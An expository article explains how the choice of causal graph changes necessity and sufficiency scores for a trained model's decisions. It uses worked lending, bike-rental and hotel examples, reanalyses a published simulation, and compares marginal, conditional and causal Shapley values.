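# How the shape of the causal graph changes counterfactual explanation scores for a trained model

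## Necessity and sufficiency scores, and why they need a causal graph

A counterfactual explanation score is the probability that a trained model's decision would have changed had one feature been different. Banks, courts and employers use such models to make decisions about people, and the models are often too complicated for anyone to see why a particular person was refused. A score gives a partial explanation, for example that a refused applicant would have had a 40% chance of approval with a longer credit history. Many other explainable AI methods measure how a feature correlates with the output. Counterfactual scores come from the theory of causation, particularly work in epidemiology and law on how likely it is that an exposure caused a particular illness or death.

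The phrase "had that feature been different" doesn't specify whether other features would have changed too. With steadier work, an applicant might also have had more savings, and the savings might have affected the bank's decision more than the work did. Or her savings might have stayed the same. An analyst records such assumptions in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B directly. Two graphs can fit the same records and the same model but lead to very different scores for the same feature.

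*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that computes these scores from a model's inputs and outputs. In one of its examples, a model refuses a loan to an applicant named Maeve. LEWIS gives the purpose of her loan a score of 28%, meaning that the model would have approved her with 28% probability had she wanted the money for furniture. A simpler lender, with invented records on 200 applicants, can show where such a score comes from. Its model gives one point for a steady job, one point for some savings and two for ample savings, and it approves anyone with at least two points. In this example, Maeve has neither a steady job nor savings, so she gets no points.

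| | No savings | Some savings | Ample savings | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job (100 people) | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| No steady job (100 people) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

### Causal graphs and interventions

A variable with arrows into it has a structural equation, which computes its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the graph. If steady work adds to savings, the equation is savings = f(job, U), where U stands for everything else that affects a person's savings, such as rent, relatives and luck. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) stresses that the strong claims in a graph are its missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out any direct influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one, whose size must be estimated from data.

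An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it deletes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it, so changing X can change its effects but not its causes. P(o|do(x)) is the approval rate if everybody had the value x. It can differ from P(o|x), the approval rate among people who already have that value. In the lender's records, 80% of people with a steady job get approval. Giving everybody a steady job might not bring the overall rate to 80%, since people with steady jobs may differ from the rest in ways that the job did not cause.

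Two variables are associated through the paths that join them in the graph. In a chain, for example, a steady job raises savings, and savings raise the deposit a person can put down on a flat. Job and deposit are then associated in the population, but not among people with equal savings, because the job affects the deposit only through savings. Statisticians call this restriction to people who share a value "conditioning", and conditioning on the middle variable of a chain blocks the path.

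A fork looks much the same in the data. If older people are more likely to have steady jobs and more likely to have savings, jobs and savings are associated although neither affects the other, and the association disappears among people of the same age. The pattern reverses with a collider, a variable that has two arrows pointing into it. Suppose steady work and inheritance are unrelated in the whole population, but each helps people buy a home. Home ownership, a feature here, is then the collider. Among home owners, a person's job carries information about inheritance, because an owner without a steady job probably inherited. Conditioning on a collider, or on one of its effects, opens a path that was closed. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* lists the three patterns as the fork rule, the chain rule and the collider rule. Together they make up d-separation, Pearl's test for whether a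 set of variables blocks every path between two others.

### The target and the prediction

A lender's problem involves two outcomes that are easy to confuse. The target, Y, is whether Maeve would repay, which the lender trained its model to predict. It belongs to the causal graph of the world, along with jobs, savings and illnesses, and its causes are whatever affects repayment there. The prediction, O, is the model's output, here approval (o) or refusal (o'). Every input the model uses has an arrow into O, and nothing else does. According to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), treating a model as a causal process requires clearly distinguishing the prediction from the attribute it predicts. *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) builds this distinction into the graph, where the prediction never causes a feature and no hidden factor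 causes both a feature and the prediction.

A feature can therefore affect the model's decision without affecting repayment, or the reverse. People with a landline might repay more often only because they move house less. A model might well use landline ownership as an input, in which case installing a landline would improve Maeve's chance of approval but not her chance of repaying. An illness could leave her unable to repay without changing the decision, if it changes none of the model's inputs.

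A feature can also affect the prediction without being an input. Galhotra and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal investigation of an online pricing algorithm that adjusted prices by the customer's distance from competitors' stores. The algorithm never used income, but people who lived far from those stores tended to have lower incomes. If income affects where people live, there is a directed path from income to price, and income can have a score above zero. Galhotra and colleagues prove that all of their scores for a feature are zero when there is no directed path from it to the prediction, however strongly the two are correlated.

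### The three scores

Let x stand for having a steady job and x' for not having one. O(x) is the decision the model would give a person if they had a steady job, whether or not they actually have one. LEWIS uses a necessity score (NEC), a sufficiency score (SUF), and a necessity and sufficiency score (NESUF).

NEC = P( O(x') = o' | X = x, O = o )

SUF = P( O(x) = o | X = x', O = o' )

NESUF = P( O(x) = o and O(x') = o' )

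NEC looks at people who have a steady job and an approval, and gives the share of them whom the model would have refused without the job. Galhotra and colleagues' example is Irrfan, an approved applicant: with a worse credit history, the model would have refused him with a probability of 53%. SUF is the score for Maeve's situation. It looks at people without a steady job whom the model refused, and gives the share who would have got the loan with one. NESUF covers the whole population and counts everyone whose decision depends on the job in this direction, approval with it and refusal without it. For a feature with two values the scores fit together:

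NESUF = P(x, o) × NEC + P(x', o') × SUF

Any of these scores can include a context k, a list of further attributes that restricts the score to people who share them. The score is global when k is empty and local, meaning specific to one kind of individual, when k includes every attribute. LEWIS sorts continuous features into bins, and for a feature with many values it reports the largest score over all pairs of values.

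### What records and experiments leave open

All three scores compare two decisions about the same person, only one of which we can observe. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a bet to distinguish this kind of question from questions about interventions. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you say heads and lose. On average, people do equally well saying heads or tails, but given that you said heads and lost, you would have won $10,000 by saying tails. SUF has the same form because it concerns people the model has already refused, and the refusal is evidence about them.

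Even a perfect randomised experiment leaves such questions open. Pearl points out that if equal shares of patients die with and without a treatment, the treatment may do nothing, or it may kill some patients and save just as many others. No one can both treat and not treat the same patient, so the two cases produce identical data.

The data do set limits, however. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the limits for a cause and an effect with two values each, using linear programming over all the ways in which individuals might respond. With the model's decision as the effect, their bounds are:

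max{ 0, [P(o) − P(o|do(x'))] / P(x, o) } ≤ NEC ≤ min{ 1, [P(o'|do(x')) − P(x', o')] / P(x, o) }

max{ 0, [P(o|do(x)) − P(o)] / P(x', o') } ≤ SUF ≤ min{ 1, [P(o|do(x)) − P(x, o)] / P(x', o') }

NESUF is at least the largest of 0, P(o|do(x)) − P(o|do(x')), P(o) − P(o|do(x')) and P(o|do(x)) − P(o). It is at most the smallest of P(o|do(x)), P(o'|do(x')), P(x, o) + P(x', o') and P(o|do(x)) − P(o|do(x')) + P(x, o') + P(x', o).

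The bounds are sharp, which means that narrowing them requires further assumptions. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) has since proved sharp closed-form bounds for causes and effects with any finite number of values.

Tian and Pearl illustrate this with a lawsuit over a drug, using invented figures. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. In records of patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. Based on the experiment alone, the drug appears to account for one death in eight among those who take it, since (0.016 − 0.014) / 0.016 = 0.125. Combining both sets of figures gives a lower bound for necessity of (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1, which means that every user who died would have lived without the drug. The records make such a difference because terminal patients avoided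 the drug, so patients' choices were related to their condition. Shu and Li note that the records would have added nothing to the experiment if those choices had been unrelated to how patients would respond.

Each bound on NEC and SUF combines ordinary frequencies with a probability that contains a do-operator. Tian and Pearl show that frequencies alone put no limit on either score, and neither do experimental results alone. A lender has plenty of frequency data and can run its model on any inputs, but it cannot assign steady jobs at random and observe the effect on people's savings. The probabilities with a do-operator therefore have to come from somewhere else, and a causal graph can supply them.

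### From the graph to a number

The usual route is backdoor adjustment. A backdoor path from X to an outcome is one that starts with an arrow into X; it carries association that X did not cause. A set of variables C meets the backdoor criterion if it contains no effects of X and blocks all such paths. Then

P(o|do(x)) = Σ over c of P(o|x, c) × P(c)

and every term on the right comes from ordinary records. In words, take the approval rate among people with a steady job at each level of C, and average these rates using the population's mix of levels.

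Two graphs are plausible for Maeve's lender. In one, a steady job raises savings, and both are inputs to the decision. No arrow points into the job, so no adjustment is needed and P(o|do(x)) is the 80% in the records. In the other, age affects both steady work and savings, the job has no effect on savings, and the lender did not record age. The path from job back through age and savings to the decision is then a backdoor path, which conditioning on savings blocks. Under this graph, if everyone had a steady job, the 130 of 200 people with at least some savings would pass, or 65%. If no one had a steady job, only the 70 people with ample savings would pass, or 35%. Both graphs can generate the lender's table exactly, so no test on the table can distinguish them.

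| | Job raises savings | Age drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate if everybody had a steady job | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Approval rate if nobody had one | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Bounds on NEC and on SUF | 0.75 to 1 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| Bounds on NESUF | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| NEC and SUF with monotonicity | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| NESUF with monotonicity | 0.6 | 0.3 |

NEC and SUF are equal here only because the invented records are symmetrical. The intervals for the two graphs do not overlap, so even someone who assumes nothing about how individuals respond must choose a graph before telling Maeve's group whether steady work would probably have got them the loan.

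The last two rows of the table rest on monotonicity, the assumption that raising the feature never turns an approval into a refusal. Under it the bounds shrink to single values. Galhotra and colleagues give the formulas for the case in which C and the context k together meet the backdoor criterion relative to X and the model's inputs:

NEC(k) = [ Σ over c of P(o'|c, x', k) × P(c|x, k) − P(o'|x, k) ] / P(o|x, k)

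SUF(k) = [ Σ over c of P(o|c, x, k) × P(c|x', k) − P(o|x', k) ] / P(o'|x', k)

NESUF(k) = Σ over c of [ P(o|x, c, k) − P(o|x', c, k) ] × P(c|k)

When age affects both features, Maeve's SUF is 0.375. Of the 100 people without a steady job, 50 have at least some savings and would pass with a job, so the sum is 0.5. Subtracting the 0.2 who already pass and dividing by the 0.8 whom the model refused gives (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.375. A direct count gives the same result. Of the 80 refused people without a job, the 30 with some savings would gain the missing point and the 50 with none would not, and 30/80 = 0.375. When the job raises savings, C is empty and the same formula gives (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75.

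Monotonicity is a stronger assumption when savings respond to the job. The lender's model is monotone in its inputs, since a steady job only ever adds a point, and that is enough if savings stay fixed. If savings can change, the assumption also requires that nobody would lose the loan because taking a steady job reduced their savings. The upper bound of 1 is reached if all 20 jobless people with ample savings would lose the loan this way, while everyone the model refused would gain it by taking a steady job. Few would believe this, but the records do not rule it out.

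The three formulas also use different weights. NEC averages over the savings of people who have a steady job, SUF over the savings of people who lack one, and NESUF over everybody's savings. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka, 2024) replaces the group averages in NEC and SUF with the population-wide P(o'|do(x')) and P(o|do(x)), respectively. This makes no difference when nothing confounds the feature. If age affected both features, however, it would put Maeve's SUF at (0.65 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5625, which is 1.5 times the correct figure. The paper's formula for NESUF agrees with LEWIS.

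### How the graph enters the score

For a model f that always gives the same output for the same inputs, Galhotra and colleagues write the probability of approval after an intervention as

P(O(x) = o) = Σ over all inputs i with f(i) = o of P( I(x) = i )

where I(x) stands for the inputs that a person would have if X were x. The formula has two ingredients: the model, which settles which inputs lead to approval, and the distribution of the inputs after the intervention. The lender can inspect its model as closely as it wishes and learn nothing about the second ingredient, which is a fact about jobs and savings. Changing the graph changes that second part while the model and the observed data stay as they are. This is how one table and one points system produce both 0.75 and 0.375. In a simulation with five small graphs, Takahashi and colleagues saw the average NESUF of one feature range from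 0 to 0.999, though there the data changed along with the graph.

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result of this kind for text classifiers. It defines the effect of a concept as the model's average output after one intervention minus its average output after another. It shows that any explanation method that uses only the observed data will rank two effects in the wrong order for some model and some data-generating process. The proof adds an unrecorded common cause that reverses the order of the effects without changing the explanations.

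Maeve has no savings, and she may want the score for people like her. If age drives both features, a steady job would leave her with one point and a refusal, so her score is zero. If the job raises savings, 80 of the 100 people without a job would pass with one and 20 would still fail. Even if all 20 were among the 50 people without savings, the other 30 would pass, so her score is at least 0.6. The SUF formula cannot be used to calculate this score, because savings are an effect of the job in this graph and the backdoor criterion forbids effects of X in the context k. An analyst who included her savings in k anyway would get zero, because the calculation would hold fixed the savings that the job would have changed. This mistake is easy to make with local scores, since it is natural to describe an individual by everything on file.

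When a user supplies no graph, LEWIS assumes monotonicity and treats the association between the feature and the decision as entirely causal, so that P(o|do(x)) = P(o|x). For Maeve's group, this gives a SUF estimate of 0.75, which is correct if the job raises savings but double the true value if age drives both the job and savings. Galhotra and colleagues defend the fallback by arguing that every explanation method makes causal assumptions, usually without stating them, and that a graph need not be perfect to be useful. The first point is fair, because "no common causes" is as much a causal claim as any arrow in a graph. The second depends on what the graph gets wrong, since a single unrecorded common cause can double the estimate in this example.

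### Shapley values

Much of the work on feature scores uses a different measure, the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It is a feature's average contribution to a prediction over all orders in which one could reveal the features. Let N be the set of n features and v(S) the expected output of the model when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature j is

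φ(j) = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

and the values of all features add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between this prediction and the average one. For Maeve, v(∅) is 0.5, the lender's overall approval rate, and v(N) is 0, her refusal. Revealing only that she has no steady job gives 0.2, and revealing only that she has no savings gives 0. The job therefore contributes ½(0.2 − 0.5) + ½(0 − 0) = −0.15 and the savings ½(0 − 0.5) + ½(0 − 0.2) = −0.35, and 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.35 = 0. A Shapley value divides up the prediction that Maeve got, whereas SUF gives the chance of a different one. The causal question returns all the same in the choice of v. In a worked example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), learning the value of one feature moves the expected output from 0.5 to 0.889, while setting that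 feature to the same value by intervention moves it only to 0.75.

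## One simulation, five graphs: how the scores moved

Takahashi and colleagues simulated two features, X and Z, and a target, Y, connected in five different causal graphs labelled A to E. For each graph, they generated data, trained a model to predict Y and estimated NESUF for both features. One feature's NESUF ranged from 0 to 0.999 across the graphs.

In the linear version, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a random error, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In graph A, X has a weight of 1 and Z has a weight of 1.5. In each of the other graphs, all the weights are equal. A nonlinear version uses squared terms. Each data set has 5,000 cases. The researchers divided the range of each feature into ten bins of equal width and the range of Y into two halves. They used CatBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict which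 half each case fell in. Ten bins give 45 pairs of values to compare, and a feature's score is the largest NESUF among them. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions.

| Graph | Arrows | X, linear | Z, linear | X, nonlinear | Z, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the target is a collider | X → Y, Z → Y | 0.367 | 0.999 | 0.377 | 0.945 |
| B: chain | X → Z → Y | 0.498 | 0.999 | 0.556 | 0.999 |
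| C: X confounds Z and Y | X → Z, X → Y, Z → Y | 0.999 | 0.325 | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| D: X is unrelated to Y | Z → Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E: fork | Z → X, Z → Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Why the scores differ

In graph A, X and Z are independent and each affects the target, so neither score needs adjustment. The target is a collider, but nobody is conditioning on it. Z has the larger weight. Whatever the value of X, the decision is negative when Z is very low and positive when Z is very high, so moving Z from one end of its range to the other changes nearly every decision. Changing X can change the decision only when Z is in the middle of its range.

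In graph B, the chain, X affects Y only through Z. Given Z, X adds no information about Y, so a good model ignores X. X still scores about 0.5 because an intervention on X also changes Z, which the model uses. X scores less than Z because Z also depends on its own random error. Galhotra and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated credit data, where age and sex affected a credit score only through account status and savings. LEWIS's estimates were close to the true scores, whereas SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, gave age and sex scores near zero.

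In graph C, X affects Y both directly and through Z. Raising X therefore raises both inputs to the model, and X's score is 0.999. Z is harder to score because X confounds its effect on Y. With backdoor adjustment for X, Z's score is 0.325 in the linear version of the graph and 0.949 in the nonlinear one.

X scores zero in both D and E, but for different reasons. In D, X is unrelated to every other variable, so its correlation with Y is also zero. In E, X and Y are correlated because Z causes both, and the correlation is 0.5 if the weights are 1. Cases in the lowest bin of X all have a low Z and get negative decisions, while cases in the highest bin all have a high Z and get positive ones. The no-graph estimate for X would therefore be 1, the highest possible score. The correct score is 0 because setting X from outside doesn't change Z, so the decision stays the same.

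Takahashi and colleagues discuss D and E together and explain the zeros by saying that X is independent of the target, Y. This is true only in D. In E, X is independent of Y only among cases with the same Z, so someone looking for features uncorrelated with Y would miss X.

They also suggest that when several features affect the target directly, the one with the stronger correlation is more important. In graph A, the correlation with Y is 0.81 for Z and 0.48 for X, which agrees with the scores. Graph C is a counterexample. X and Z both affect Y directly, and with weights of 1 the correlation with Y is 0.82 for X and 0.87 for Z, yet Z has by far the lower reported score.

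### Bins and the largest pair

Five of the ten linear scores are 0.999 or 1, largely because each score is the maximum over all pairs of bins. The effect is easiest to see with an ideal model, which always predicts the likelier half of Y's range. In graph A, Y ranges from 0 to 3.5, so the halves meet at 1.75. The random error averages 0.5, so the ideal model gives a positive decision when X + 1.5Z is above 1.25. In graph D, where Z has a weight of 1, the same reasoning gives a positive decision when Z is above 0.5.

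Z alone determines the decision in D, while both Z and X affect it in A. Z still scores about 1 in both graphs because moving it from the lowest bin to the highest changes every decision. A smaller increase, from 0.35 to 0.65, changes every decision in D but only 45% of them in A.

The maximum score can also hide the effect of confounding. In graph C with weights of 1, the ideal model gives a positive decision when X + Z is above 1.5. Cases with Z = 0.7 all get negative decisions and cases with Z = 1.3 all get positive ones, so the no-graph estimate for this pair of values is 1. Setting Z to these values by intervention would change only 60% of the decisions, because X would stay the same. For the lowest and highest bins, however, the no-graph estimate and the correct score are both 1, so the maximum is the same with either method.

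The scores also depend on the number of bins. A score compares the average case in one bin with the average case in another, and wide bins bring these averages closer together. For X in graph A, the ideal model's score is 0.33 with two bins, 0.53 with five and 0.6 with ten, and it approaches 0.67 as the bins get narrower, even though the model and the graph stay the same. This makes it hard to compare the scores of features with different numbers of bins.

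Choosing the largest of many estimates also favours those that are too high by chance. The LiNGAM Project's *Causal Explanations with LEWIS*, a worked example from the software project of Shimizu, one of the three researchers, prints the estimates for every pair of bins. It has six features with five bins each and 400 test cases. In the equations that generated the data, the feature x0 steadily raises the target, so its largest score should come from moving it from the lowest bin to the highest. That move has an estimate of 0.12, but moving x0 from the lowest bin to the middle one has an estimate of 0.16, which becomes the feature's score. Another feature, x3, slightly lowers the target, yet its largest estimated NESUF, 0.26, comes from raising it from the lowest bin to the next. The trained model may have learned some of these irregularities, in which case part of the score is genuine. The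 problem shrinks with larger samples. Galhotra and colleagues found that their NESUF estimates varied less and approached the true values as they added data.

### Do the numbers add up?

The design is simple enough that we can calculate what an ideal model would score. The table below gives these scores for the linear version, with ten bins and all weights in graphs B to E set to 1.

| Graph | Positive decision when | X, calculated | X, reported | Z, calculated | Z, reported |
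|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X + 1.5Z > 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.367 | 1 | 0.999 |
| B | Z > 1 | 0.9 | 0.498 | 1 | 0.999 |
| C | X + Z > 1.5 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.325 |
| D | Z > 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | Z > 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The score for X in graph A is the difference between two proportions. When X is in its lowest bin, where it averages 0.05, Z must be above 0.8 for a positive decision, which is true in 20% of cases. When X is in its highest bin, where it averages 0.95, Z only has to be above 0.2, which is true in 80% of cases, so the difference is 0.6. In graph B, the share of positive decisions equals the value of X, so the difference is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

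The seven reported scores at or near 0 or 1 agree with the calculation, and the three in between are all too low. Chance can't explain this, because averaging over 100 repetitions removes most random error and taking a maximum pushes estimates up. With two features and 5,000 cases, CatBoost should come close to an ideal model.

For graphs A and B, the most likely explanation is that the simulation used weights other than the stated ones. In graph B, a shared weight of about 0.55 would give X its reported score of 0.498. In graph A, Z's weight would have to be about 2.45 times X's, rather than 1.5 times, to give 0.367. The reported correlations for graph A don't fit the stated weights either. Weights of 1 and 1.5 imply correlations with Y of 0.49 for X and 0.73 for Z, or 0.37 and 0.62 after Y is split into halves, but the reported values are 0.48 and 0.81. The nonlinear results fit better.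 If each arrow squares its cause, with the weights in the table, X should score about 0.45 in graph A and about 0.5 in graph B, compared with the reported 0.377 and 0.556.

Despite these discrepancies, Z scores higher than X in both the calculated and the reported figures for graphs A and B. The order differs for graph C, where X and Z tie in the calculation but X scores three times as high as Z in the reported figures.

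### Missing combinations in graph C

Different weights can't explain the 0.325 for Z in graph C. Whatever the value of X, the decision is negative when Z is in its lowest bin and positive when Z is in its highest bin. Setting Z to its highest bin instead of its lowest would therefore change every decision. This holds for any common weight of 0.25 or more.

The score is probably low because the data lack the cases that the adjustment needs. The adjustment has to compare cases in the highest and lowest bins of Z at each level of X, but no level of X has both. With weights of 1, Z equals X plus an error between 0 and 1, so a case in the highest bin (1.8 to 2) must have an X of at least 0.8, and a case in the lowest bin (0 to 0.2) must have an X of at most 0.2.

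Statisticians call the missing requirement overlap, which means that every value of the feature has to occur at every level of the variables used for adjustment. A correct graph doesn't guarantee overlap. Graph C shows exactly which variables to adjust for, but the adjustment still fails because there are too few cases. Taking the largest score makes this problem worse, because bins that are far apart tend to have the largest effects and the least overlap.

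An estimate for such a pair depends on how the software fills the gap. If it leaves out any level of X at which one of the two values of Z never occurs, the largest score over all pairs of bins would be about 0.5 in the linear version. The software can instead predict the missing entries. Galhotra and colleagues estimated their probabilities with a regression fitted to the model's predictions on test data, and a regression returns a value for any combination. The LiNGAM Project's *Source code for lingam.lewis* uses a random forest (an average of many decision trees) for this. For a high Z with a low X, a forest bases its prediction on cases with a high Z and a high X, or on cases with a low X and a moderate Z. These have opposite decisions, so the prediction depends on which feature the trees happen to split on first. The code also changes any score below 0 to 0 and any score above 1 to 1,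 so an impossible estimate can look like an ordinary score.

The nonlinear version lacks the same combinations, but Z scores 0.949 there. Leaving out levels of X can't explain this score, since it would have kept the maximum below 0.4. Some form of prediction must have supplied values for the missing combinations, and its results were close to correct in one version and far off in the other. Takahashi and colleagues don't comment on the difference or describe how they estimated the probabilities, so missing overlap remains an inference from the design.

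A score below 1 could also be correct for this particular model. CatBoost learned from the same data, which has no cases with a high Z and a low X, so it may give such cases negative decisions where the ideal model would not. Running the trained model on the missing combinations would show whether it does. This is possible even if such cases may never occur in the real world, because the model gives a decision for any combination of X and Z. These are its only inputs, so its output for each combination is what the adjustment formula requires.

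### What changed besides the graph

The data and the model changed along with the graph, so the simulation doesn't isolate the graph's effect. The ideal decision rule is Z > 1 in graph B and X + Z > 1.5 in graph C. Part of the rise in X's score, from 0.498 in B to 0.999 in C, therefore comes from a model that now uses X directly. Measuring the graph's effect alone would require scoring one fixed model on one data set under several graphs. Graphs D and E come closest, since their ideal models follow the same rule and X scores zero in both, but their data still differ.

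Takahashi and colleagues also explain the zeros using the wrong outcome. They argue that X scores zero in D and E because changing X cannot change the target, but NESUF measures changes in the prediction, and X is one of the model's inputs. In graph D, the share of positive decisions would differ between the bins of X by chance, and with 5,000 cases the largest difference would be about 0.07. The reported values are exactly 0, which suggests that the researchers took them from the graph, where X has no path to Y, instead of estimating them from the model's decisions.

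For an ideal model with ten bins, this makes no difference, because such a model doesn't use X in either graph. It would matter with coarser bins. If the model in graph E received Z in three bins instead of ten, the middle bin would include values of Z both above and below 0.5. A high X suggests a high Z, so the best model would use X for cases in that bin. Moving X from 0.5 to 1.5 would change the decision for all of these cases, which are a third of the population, so X would have a NESUF of at least 0.33 even though it has no effect on Y. If the model didn't receive Z at all, it would rely entirely on X, and the score would be 1.

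## Season, temperature and bike rentals: chain and fork with identical data

To see what the graph alone does to a score, we can keep one model and one data set and turn a single arrow round. Take two features, X and Z. Each is 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the other half, and they agree in 80% of cases. The model gives a positive decision exactly when Z = 1, and it ignores X. Out of 100 cases:

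| | Z = 0 (negative decision) | Z = 1 (positive decision) |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 40 | 10 |
| X = 1 | 10 | 40 |

This table could come from a bike rental firm that forecasts a busy day whenever the temperature is high. X is the season (1 for the warm half of the year), Z is the temperature and O is the forecast. The season affects the temperature, which determines the forecast, so the graph is the chain X → Z → O. The same table could come from a hotel that forecasts a full house throughout the warm half of the year. In that case Z is the season and X is the temperature, so Z affects both X and O, which makes the graph a fork.

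### One table, scored twice

In the chain, no arrow points into X, so the probabilities after an intervention equal the ordinary frequencies:

P(o|do(X=1)) = P(o|X=1) = 40/50 = 0.8

P(o|do(X=0)) = P(o|X=0) = 10/50 = 0.2

With monotonicity, the scores are

NESUF = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

NEC = [P(o'|do(X=0)) − P(o'|X=1)] / P(o|X=1) = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75

SUF = [P(o|do(X=1)) − P(o|X=0)] / P(o'|X=0) = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75

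These agree with one another, since 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6.

Here, monotonicity means that no day would be warm in the cold season but cool in the warm season, which is a reasonable assumption about weather. Without this assumption, the scores have the same bounds as the lender's scores did when the job raised savings.

In the fork, the path from X back through Z to the decision is a backdoor path, and adjusting for Z blocks it:

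P(o|do(X=1)) = P(o|X=1, Z=1) × P(Z=1) + P(o|X=1, Z=0) × P(Z=0) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

P(o|do(X=0)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

NESUF = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

NEC weights the levels of Z as they occur among cases with X = 1, and SUF as they occur among cases with X = 0:

NEC = (0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0

SUF = (1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0

The zeros don't depend on monotonicity. Heating the air around the hotel in January doesn't change the season, so every forecast stays the same. Overlap also holds, because all four combinations of X and Z occur.

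The no-graph estimate is 0.6 for NESUF and 0.75 for NEC and SUF whichever graph is true, so it matches the true scores for the bike firm but is entirely wrong for the hotel. Z's scores are 1 in both graphs because setting Z fixes the decision, so the direction of the arrow between the features affects only the scores of the feature the model ignores.

### Three ways to divide one prediction

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) do the same exercise with Shapley values. They use two features, X1 and X2, each with mean zero, and the mean of X2 given X1 = x1 is αx1. The model is f = βx2, so it ignores X1. Four graphs can produce this distribution of features.

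| Graph | Arrows between the features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | X1 → X2 | Season affects temperature; the model predicts bike rentals from temperature |
| Fork | X2 → X1 | Season affects temperature; the model predicts hotel occupancy from season |
| Confounder | Hidden cause → X1 and X2 | A genetic predisposition affects obesity and sleep apnoea; the model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea |
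| Cycle | X1 → X2 and X2 → X1 | Obesity and sleep apnoea affect each other; the model is the same |

With two features there are four values of v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known. Three of them are the same in every graph: v(∅) = 0, v({X2}) = βx2 and v({X1, X2}) = βx2. All the disagreement is about v({X1}), which is β times the X2 that one should expect on learning X1. There are three ways to calculate it:

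- Marginal Shapley values draw X2 from the whole population, whatever X1 is. The average is zero, so v({X1}) = 0.
- Conditional Shapley values draw X2 from the cases that have X1 = x1, so v({X1}) = αβx1.
- Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduce, draw X2 from its distribution after do(X1 = x1). This gives αβx1 in the chain and the cycle, where X1 affects X2, and 0 in the fork and the confounder graph, where it doesn't.

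The ordinary Shapley value averages over both orders of revealing the features. If X1 comes first, it gets v({X1}) and X2 gets the remainder. If X2 comes first, it gets all of βx2 and X1 gets nothing. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) proposes using only the orders in which causes come before their effects. The paper combines this rule with conditional values, but the rule also works with causal values.

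Every combination of graph and method gives one of three results. The last column shows the credit for X1 and X2 when α = 0.5, β = 3, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, which make the prediction 3.

| Pattern | Credit for X1 | Credit for X2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | βx2 | (0, 3) |
| Even split | ½αβx1 | βx2 − ½αβx1 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Root cause | αβx1 | βx2 − αβx1 | (3, 0) |

The even split halves the effect of X1 through X2, which is αβx1, not the prediction itself. The two are equal in this example because x2 = 1 is the expected value when x1 = 2. For the bike firm, this is a summer day with normal summer weather, so the root-cause pattern gives temperature a score of 0. If the day were hotter, with x2 = 2, the prediction would be 6 and the three patterns would give (0, 6), (1.5, 4.5) and (3, 3).

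Heskes and colleagues obtain the following patterns.

| Graph | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Direct only | Even split | Root cause | Even split | Root cause |
| Fork | Direct only | Even split | Direct only | Direct only | Direct only |
| Confounder | Direct only | Even split | Even split | Direct only | Direct only |
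| Cycle | Direct only | Even split | Even split | Even split | Even split |

Marginal and conditional values are the same in every row, so neither can reflect the direction of an arrow. Conditional values credit temperature for hotel occupancy, although raising the temperature would not bring in guests. The asymmetric conditional version corrects this in the fork but not in the confounder graph, where neither obesity nor apnoea causes the other. Both orders therefore count, and obesity gets credit only for being associated with apnoea. Marginal values give X1 no credit in the fork or the confounder graph, but they also give it none in the chain and the cycle, where it affects X2. Only the causal versions give X1 credit exactly when it affects X2.

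The opening example follows the same patterns. For a case with X = 1 and Z = 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between X and Z. In the chain, causal values give 0.15 to X and 0.35 to Z, while asymmetric causal values give 0.3 to X and 0.2 to Z. In the fork, both kinds of values give 0 to X and 0.5 to Z. X therefore gets credit only in the chain, which is also where its NESUF is above zero.

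### Direct and indirect effects

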